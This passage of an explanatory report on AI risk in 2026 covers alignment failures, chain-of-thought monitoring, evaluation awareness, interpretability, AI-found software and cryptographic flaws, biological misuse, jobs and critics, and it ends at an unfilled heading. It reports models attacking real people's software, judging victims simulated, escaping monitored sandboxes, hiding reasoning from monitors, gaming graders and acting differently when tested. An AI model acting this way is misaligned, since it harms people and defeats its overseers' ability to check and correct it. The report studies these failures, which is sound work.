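Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, observed something similar in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had attacked real people's software during one of the institute's tests, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations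 where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Teaching such a model the rule again is unlikely to help much, because it can already state the right answer.

The two weaknesses make each other worse. Companies use more and more reinforcement learning on hard tasks because it makes models more capable. This training puts more pressure on whatever good character the model had from pretraining, and people will use the resulting models in more situations than any grader has covered.

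### Reading the chain of thought

Without a theory of generalization, developers can only find out how well alignment training has worked by checking the model. Pachocki thinks that the ability to check may now matter more than the training methods. OpenAI is counting mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI reads the model's written reasoning, often along with its actions, and looks for signs of trouble, such as a plan to fake a result. The monitor can then block the action or alert a person. Researchers also use the reasoning to study why a model did what it did.

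The method depends on developers rewarding the model only for the outcome of its reasoning during training. If the reasoning itself is left unscored, the model has no direct incentive in training to hide anything there. If developers instead penalised any chain of thought that mentioned cheating, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The second option would score higher if cheating still earned a reward. After enough training, the monitor might read innocent reasoning from a model that cheats as often as before.

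OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since o1-preview, its first reasoning model, whose chain of thought it hid from users. A company that shows customers a model's full reasoning will soon want to supervise that reasoning to make it presentable, and Pachocki writes that avoiding this pressure was the main reason for hiding it. OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

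A chain of thought is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, but *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, argues that for most practical purposes it only has to let a reader identify what matters, such as whether an action will cause harm. Monitors that read chains of thought have caught reward hacking and shown when a model recognised that it was being tested. They can't be expected to catch bad behaviour that requires no written reasoning. Pachocki hoped that dangerous plans would be complicated enough to require it.

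OpenAI's evaluations now indicate that it can rely on this method less and less, and Pachocki gives three causes:

- **Mixed uses of the reasoning.** Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning they want to leave alone.
- **Control over the reasoning.** Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning process and at manipulating it.
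- **Less need for written reasoning.** Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down, so a monitor has less to read.

Developers might be able to fix the first problem by separating private reasoning from messages more strictly. Models' reduced need for written reasoning is harder to fix because it comes from the same pretraining gains that developers want.

Pachocki thinks the problems may be solvable. He hopes researchers will learn how different training objectives interact and be able to combine this kind of monitoring with monitoring of the network's internal activity. He also expects AI progress to be "increasingly... bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". That will happen only if companies wait until they are confident, which competition discourages.

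### What the British testers measured

The concern here is monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts inside and outside the companies and warned that much of today's oversight depends on conditions that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. Taylor was fairly relaxed at the time, and informally called existing oversight "pretty decent".

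By December the institute had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One experiment tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, but the sevenfold difference is too large for estimation error alone to explain. A model that can do the equivalent of 40 minutes of student work in this way could also do a good deal of planning without writing it down.

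In another experiment, the testers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. These were explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often models do anything like this in ordinary use.

The institute also asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by a code name, escaped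 unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so the rate does not rise with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

None of this shows that models evade monitors on their own initiative. But monitors are meant for cases where alignment has failed, so it makes sense to ask what a model could get past them if it tried. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

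### When a model recognises a test

Developers also rely on pre-release tests that put a model in a tempting situation to see what it does. These tests are informative only if the model would behave the same way outside them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

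A little arithmetic shows how much it could matter. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r* its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and *u* its rate in the runs where it notices nothing. The testers then measure

measured rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If *a* is 0.96, the measured rate of bad behaviour is then only 4% of *u*. Testers who saw bad behaviour in 0.1% of runs would report that the model was very safe, even though it behaved badly in 2.5% of runs when it didn't suspect a test.

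The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can consider that something might be a test without acting on the idea. Anthropic used a stricter measure in its audit of Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator looked at the model's internal activity as well as its text, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The post also criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

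When a model suspects it is being tested, the results could overstate the danger as well as understate it. A model that expects to be graded may behave better than usual, but Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse partly because it had concluded that its victims weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, since a model may also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. If models reliably did that, their suspicions wouldn't distort test results.

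Good test results are hard to interpret for now, because models may behave better when they notice they are being tested. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared after the July incident, and both found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or better at noticing the test. Both organisations had unusually good access but could not settle the question, so it is unclear whether the models became safer at all.

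OpenAI has the same difficulty. Its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). More realistic test data would help, because models can recognize a test by its inconsistencies. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and during real work inside the company. This avoids much of the problem with staged tests, but it makes OpenAI rely more on monitoring just as models are becoming harder to monitor.

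### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research might offer a way around both problems. It studies the activity inside a network, so researchers need not take a model's written reasoning or its behaviour in tests at face value. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models completely, by breaking each network into components with a clear meaning and working out how they combine to produce behaviour. With that understanding, people could in principle check a model for bad aims before using it.

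On December 3, Lindsey's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities and now concentrates on work likely to help safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. However, the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

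One reason for the change is the decline of written reasoning. Lindsey's team worries that models will do more of their thinking internally, where someone who reads only their text can't find it. The team found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also notes that OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So AISI and both companies see the same trend. The incidents of 2026 are another reason, because investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

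Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Interpretability tools that work on today's models are still very useful, and without them developers would have no way to deal with models that reason silently. But two leading teams have stopped putting full understanding first, and people would need full understanding to be sure that a model has no hidden aims.

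### Christiano's argument about scores

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned language models into helpful assistants by rewarding answers that people preferred. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

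Comparing two hypothetical models shows why this worries him. One tries to help the user, and the other tries to get the highest score. Both do the same thing and get the same reward when the grader judges correctly, but the second can get more when the grader makes a mistake. Training therefore favours the second model, even though nobody intended that. A better grader makes fewer mistakes, which weakens this pressure but does not reverse it. More capable models also find more of the remaining mistakes, including some that people would miss.

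A model of the second kind would also do well in safety tests, since a test is another thing to score well on. Christiano thinks this has begun. He said in a lecture that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

His estimates of the danger are unusually high for someone on an AI developer's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him opening the first lecture with a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel,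 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

The argument about scores is stronger than Christiano's estimates of the risk. Developers see reward hacking regularly, and it's easy to see how training produces it. For a takeover to happen, models would also have to become far more capable very soon (Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down), their pursuit of scores would have to turn into a pursuit of control, and people would have to fail to notice or correct it in time. Christiano has thought about these steps for longer than almost anyone, but his percentages are judgements, since nobody can calculate them from data.

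He does expect current methods, such as fixing reward hacks and building better graders, to work for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while improving themselves.

### Why safety research gets weaker feedback

Capabilities researchers can often score a change within hours and keep it if the score goes up. Pachocki notes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Value alignment is among the hardest to quantify, especially in the situations that matter most.

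Part of the reason is that the worst failures may be rare. If a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean trials, it could still fail as often as once in every 3,300 tasks. At ten million tasks a day, that would be about 3,000 failures a day. Testers can run more trials, but they have to start again with each new model, and companies now release new models every few months.

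The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Developers most want to know what a very capable model would do if it had a real chance to escape control. They can't safely give it one, and if they stage one, the model may recognise that it's staged. Tests of programming don't have this problem, because a program that passes a well-made test usually works in real use too.

If this explanation is right, safety work should advance quickly wherever someone has found a good measure, and some evidence suggests it does. One measure of protection against misuse is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*,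 from December 2025. The institute could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 2027 to become as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, using an automated system. Both examples concern stopping people from misusing a model, and they tell us little about whether the model itself has good values.

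### How far alignment is improving

The developers who give these warnings also report progress on alignment. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and credits advances that OpenAI had long worked on. But AISI found that Astra carried out attacks outside its task more often than Sol did in simulated security exercises (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Both findings could be correct, because alignment training can improve a model's behaviour on most tasks and still leave it worse in one difficult kind of situation, which is the weakness Pachocki describes.

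He is also concerned that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in intelligence, so keeping pace would not be enough. The same flaw can do more damage in a more capable model. People also trust such a model with more important work, and it encounters more situations that its training did not cover, so its failure rate has to fall just to keep the total risk the same.

Outside the companies, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly concluded in October that rapid progress in capabilities had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, who earlier worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work. But in an interview recorded in June, he told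 Tom Reed he was alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

Another way to judge whether safety is keeping up would be to compare the effort going into safety with the effort going into capabilities. Evans said in 2025 that "a lot less" was going into safety, but he gave no figure, and current numbers for safety's share of staff, papers or compute are hard to find. Even good numbers would be difficult to interpret, because some research could reasonably be counted as either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research and made AI assistants commercially useful, while chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only because OpenAI had built reasoning models. Pachocki uses both examples to argue that progress in alignment has usually been tied to progress in AI generally.

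## The case that defences and institutions cannot adapt in time

Developers' third concern is that people will not have enough time to adapt to AI. This concern would remain even if every model behaved as its makers intended. A model that follows instructions will also follow a criminal's. Models may find weaknesses in software before anyone has time to repair them, or become able to do a profession's work before the people in it can find other jobs. The harm depends on when these abilities arrive as well as how great they are. People learned to live with aircraft and powerful drugs because they had decades to develop inspections and laws.

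### Why laws lag behind

Dario Amodei set out this argument in two long essays in 2026, and changed his mind between them about what governments should do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses" appearing in a data centre around 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He thought AI of this kind could be one or two years away, though possibly much further.

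To deal with it, he proposed a modest measure, transparency laws that would make developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. California and New York had already passed such laws, with Anthropic's support. Legislators who write detailed rules before they know what a danger looks like may require pointless tests and miss the real problem, and a law is hard to correct. Transparency would provide the evidence for narrower and better rules later.

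That plan works only if enough time passes between the first clear evidence of a danger and the danger itself. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that there would no longer be enough time. He compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello while an army is cutting down his forest. Congress can take several years to act, he argues, and in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses.

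The Collingridge dilemma is the old problem in technology policy that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Fast progress makes it worse by shortening the period in which the effects are visible and still manageable.

Amodei concluded that this period had begun mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed banks and governments in the spring. He now wanted rules like those for aircraft, with an outside body testing every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. It would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He thought policymakers' early measures were still "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

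He had already written in January that it might soon be time for a specific law on biological weapons, so the change was less abrupt than it looks. Still, his general advice went out of date in five months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. He also sees some hope, because public worry about AI has made politicians unusually willing to act.

Slow institutions can also hold back AI's benefits. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and Amodei expects AI to produce far more drug candidates than regulators can handle. He therefore wants drug regulators to approve good treatments faster. He also wants other regulators to gain the power to stop dangerous models.

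### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Computer security offers the best evidence for the timing argument, because people have counted both attacks and repairs. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner did not intend. Most large programs contain many that nobody has noticed. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to its model Mythos Preview so they could find and fix their vulnerabilities before attackers had a model as good.

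Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

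Once someone finds a software flaw, people have to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that no fix already exists and write a report. The program's maintainers then have to design and release a patch, and users have to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but people still had to do most of the remaining work. Anthropic concluded that the limit on software security used to be how quickly people could find flaws, and was now how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them.

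Mythos Preview found flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, faster than people checked and patched them. It had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

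Part of that gap came from the early date, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to the load on people who already had too much to do. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) describes this load from the perspective of the unpaid volunteers who do most of the security work on open-source JavaScript, the language that runs on almost every website. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of those projects, stopped all its security work for nearly three weeks from September 17 so that people could rest. Even so, it published a record 34 vulnerabilities that month.

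### How a backlog grows

Simple arithmetic explains why a faster search can overwhelm a repair team that is working as well as ever. If people find *d* flaws a week and fix *r*, then a backlog that starts at *B*₀ will, after *t* weeks, be

*B* = *B*₀ + (*d* − *r*) × *t*.

If a team has a backlog of *B* flaws and fixes *r* a week, a newly found flaw waits about *B*/*r* weeks to be fixed. Suppose a team with no backlog finds five flaws a week and fixes five, then gets a tool that raises the number it finds to 50. The backlog grows by 45 a week and reaches 540 after twelve weeks, when a new flaw faces a wait of 108 weeks. If the team had doubled its repair rate on the day it got the tool, the backlog would still be 480 and the wait 48 weeks. Teams can shorten the wait for the worst flaws by fixing them first, but only if they can identify them.

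The same example shows why the speed of progress matters as well as the final level of ability. If the team increases its repair rate by 50% a year, which is fast for an organisation that has to recruit and train people, it needs 5.7 years to go from five repairs a week to 50. Over the same period, the tool's discovery rate also rises tenfold, to 50 flaws a week. About 9,000 unfixed flaws build up if that rise happens all at once, but no backlog forms if discovery also grows by 50% a year.

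Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings has followed the first pattern. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, compared the record on two dates eight weeks apart. The last row below is the total minus the fixed, withdrawn and duplicate findings.

| Findings in Anthropic's record (VulnCheck) | September 8 | November 2 | Change |
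|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 | +1,668 |
| Remaining | 25,704 | 35,660 | +9,956 |

VulnCheck calls this a staggering failure, which goes too far. Many maintainers patch a program without replying to the report, so the count misses their fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked Anthropic's own dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the flaws. The count also leaves out everything that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own software. And Anthropic had passed only 5,087 findings to maintainers, so most of the backlog was waiting for someone to check it. None of this reverses the trend, because even if maintainers had made all 629 fixes within those eight weeks, the number of unfixed flaws would have grown by more than 9,000.

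It is harder to tell how many of these findings matter. Outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of them, and judged 94.2% of those valid. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings in May and found one vulnerability, of low severity. VulnCheck has identified 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic discovered, and knows of attackers using only two. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that he could not make sense of Anthropic's data and that the company was asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does. But these are fair reasons to think that the backlog contains far fewer dangerous flaws than its size suggests.

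Finding a flaw does not make a program less safe, because the flaw was already there. The danger comes when attackers can find it too. In May, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models like Mythos Preview. The rise in duplicates suggests that other people are already finding some of the same flaws, and VulnCheck had warned that this would become more likely the longer reports sat unused. Attackers may not need to search for flaws themselves. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, which leaves maintainers less time to issue a patch.

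AI can also speed up repairs, so some developers argue that defenders need stronger models quickly. Companies that used Claude on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They could act that fast because they owned the code and paid the people who worked on it. A program has a limited number of old flaws, so discoveries of them should eventually slow, and Anthropic expects software to end up much safer. It worries about the period before then, when discovery outpaces patching.

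### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar problem in cryptography, a part of the internet that takes even longer to repair. Cryptography keeps bank logins and private messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, too hard to solve. The companies' researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

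The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to publish. They have not named the affected systems, described their methods or given exact dates for the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

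The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics. Cryptographers designed them to withstand quantum computers, which could one day solve some of the problems that older systems depend on for security. Both companies had planned to finish this move "several years out", but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for their critical systems.

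Governments and other companies had been working to similar or slower timetables. An executive order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to complete the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most valuable systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Google was aiming for 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up immediately. A cryptographer interviewed in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning "quite rare".

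Changing cryptography is slow because it is built into websites, software, payment systems and devices that may stay in use for decades. Delay is costly even before anyone can break the old systems, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA believes adversaries are already doing this. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca captures the problem. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the move to new cryptography takes *y* years and attackers will break the old kind in *z* years, then some secrets will leak whenever

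*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years and moving to a new encryption system takes five. If the old system is broken twelve years after the move begins, attackers can read messages from the last three years of the move while they still need to be secret. If AI brings the break forward to six years, attackers can read everything sent during the move and in the four years before it, and it is too late to protect those earlier messages. The mathematical discovery is the same in both cases, and only its timing differs.

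It is hard to judge how serious the new weaknesses are while the details remain secret. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly. An attacker who finds a weakness still has much more work to do before they can read someone's messages. The best public evidence that the new weaknesses are important is that two competing companies have brought forward an expensive change to their own systems by years. Secrecy gives defenders time, but other organisations must decide how urgently to act without knowing which of their systems are affected.

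There is some doubt about the newer standards too. Earlier in the same week, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of them. The results do not break the standards in practice, but the company is now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, assessed the research and remains confident in them. An organisation that spends years moving to one of these standards may still have to replace it, and security specialists increasingly advise building systems whose cryptography is easy to change.

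### Biological misuse

Amodei considers biology the most frightening area of misuse. Few people have the skill to make a biological weapon, and they rarely want to because they tend to have careers and a lot to lose. People who want to kill at random usually lack the training and patience. He fears that AI could guide them through work that now takes years of study.

Defence against an outbreak is also slower than defence against a hacker. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. A disease spreads by itself, while health services have to detect it, develop a vaccine and organise treatment for large numbers of people. Amodei therefore puts more weight on prevention, but when he wrote in January, US law did not require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. In a study at MIT, 36 of 38 such companies filled an order that included the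 sequence of a deadly flu virus.

The evidence that AI makes a biological attack more likely is limited. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple a person's chance of success in several relevant areas, and the company added filters that block dangerous answers. The estimates are the developer's own, and no one is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people who would gain most from such help may never try, because the work takes months and could infect them. He would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become possible, but he thinks the risk over several years is serious and that attacks could kill millions.

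By June he was writing that biological risks "may soon follow" those in computer security. Screening laws and better air disinfection would make the same model less dangerous, but both take years to put in place. Developers can add filters much sooner, but they are not all required to, and Amodei reports that in some models filters account for close to 5% of the computing cost of answering users.

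### Jobs

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Economies have absorbed larger changes. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and when machines took over the work, their descendants found other jobs. Amodei gives several reasons to expect more trouble this time. The first is speed, because people need time to retrain and employers need time to create new kinds of work.

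If an occupation shrinks slowly, retirement alone can account for the lost jobs. When its workers are spread evenly over a 40-year career, a fortieth of them retire each year, so employers can halve their staff in 20 years by not replacing retirees, without dismissing anyone. If they halve it in five years, only an eighth of the workers retire in that time, and another three eighths have to find other work at about the same time. Retirement helps even less with entry-level jobs, because the workers are mostly young, and the easiest way for employers to cut these jobs is to stop hiring.

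Amodei concedes that speed alone would make the transition painful but would not stop the labour market from recovering eventually. He fears lasting unemployment because AI may become good at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. Slower progress would ease the transition but would not settle whether AI will become that capable. Some of the policies he proposed in June are meant to give people more time to adjust, such as tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. He also accepts that many businesses will take years to adopt AI, and some critics expect this slow adoption to determine how quickly AI has effects everywhere.

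In January Amodei agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs, and the evidence since then is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that in the US jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The American and French results are consistent with employers first responding to AI by hiring fewer beginners, but the Canadian result suggests that young people may be struggling for other reasons. None of the three studies shows a shock on the scale Amodei predicted,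 although his prediction covers the period to 2030.

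## Critics who find the concern overstated, self-interested or too mild

The mixed evidence on jobs is roughly what some critics would have predicted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect models to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they classed AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology.

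### Why better models may change society slowly

In one example from Kapoor and colleagues, a drug takes three years to discover and another seven and a half to get through trials and approval. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the whole process would shrink from 10.5 years to 7.8, and even instant discovery would leave seven and a half years. Kapoor and colleagues want people to work on shortening that remaining time, for instance by asking what stops regulators from accepting computer simulations in place of some trials.

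They accuse many AI executives of ignoring such limits, and cite Amodei's prediction that AI could compress a century of progress into a few years. That is only partly fair to Amodei, who also wants regulators to approve good drugs faster. They add that some of the industry's fiercest opponents make the same mistake, because treating slower model development as the main protection also assumes that a model's abilities alone determine its effects.

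The developers' best answer is that the dangers they fear depend much less on cooperation from institutions than the benefits do. A criminal can use a capable model without anyone's approval, while a regulator has to approve a new drug before patients can benefit from it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing the company to adopt them. AI research also faces few institutional delays, since a company can use a new model to help develop the next one as soon as the new model runs.

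### Research that nobody can easily score

Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to test for it regularly to give people early warning, but they question the existing evidence. Most tests of automated research use tasks where anyone can verify success, such as making a program run faster. They agree that models have improved rapidly on these tasks, but see a "growing chasm" between those results and performance on open-ended tasks, where a researcher has to work out what would count as a good answer.

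Kapoor and other researchers tried to measure this with a method called shadow evaluation, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central question of a strong unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the graders knew the problem far better than an overworked anonymous reviewer would.

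The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each of two questions: how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. *Nature*'s report on the study, which the Chinese site Huxiu republished, describes competent engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature well and caught some of their own fabrications. The authors still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents committed to a hypothesis too early and did not backtrack when their methods failed. They reviewed their own work too leniently, narrowed their conclusions until little was left, and finished with a good deal of time and money unspent.

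Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have solved a problem one way may be hard on other approaches. Some experts also thought that stricter guidance for the agents would have prevented some of the mistakes. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar failure on a test with a numerical score. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Success was measurable here, so the missing score can't be the whole explanation, and the models seem to have had trouble finding the idea.

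OpenAI's own figures from November don't contradict the critics much. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development". But the developers' concern requires only that agents make human researchers much faster, not that they do open-ended research alone, and there is good evidence that agents already help. The gap between how well agents do on tasks that can be scored and on open-ended research could even deepen developers' worry that automation will help capabilities research more than alignment research, where few answers can be scored.

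### Why these critics put resilience first

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Even if one company aligned its models perfectly and sold them only to trustworthy customers, people would still face whatever models other companies release. They therefore want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They call societal resilience the most neglected and say it must become central. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand an attack or a failure, for example by repairing its software quickly.

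Developers agree that resilience matters, and OpenAI's leaders named it in June as one of the things that must keep pace. They would add that resilience takes time to build and depends on the same slow institutions. The volunteers who maintain open-source software are the kind of bottleneck these critics describe, and in that case the bottleneck delayed the defence. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they object to people who treat preserving existing institutions as a goal in itself. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether institutions can reform fast enough without a deliberate slowdown. Nobody has measured that, but the patching record so far supports Amodei.

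### Jensen Huang's rejection of the alarm

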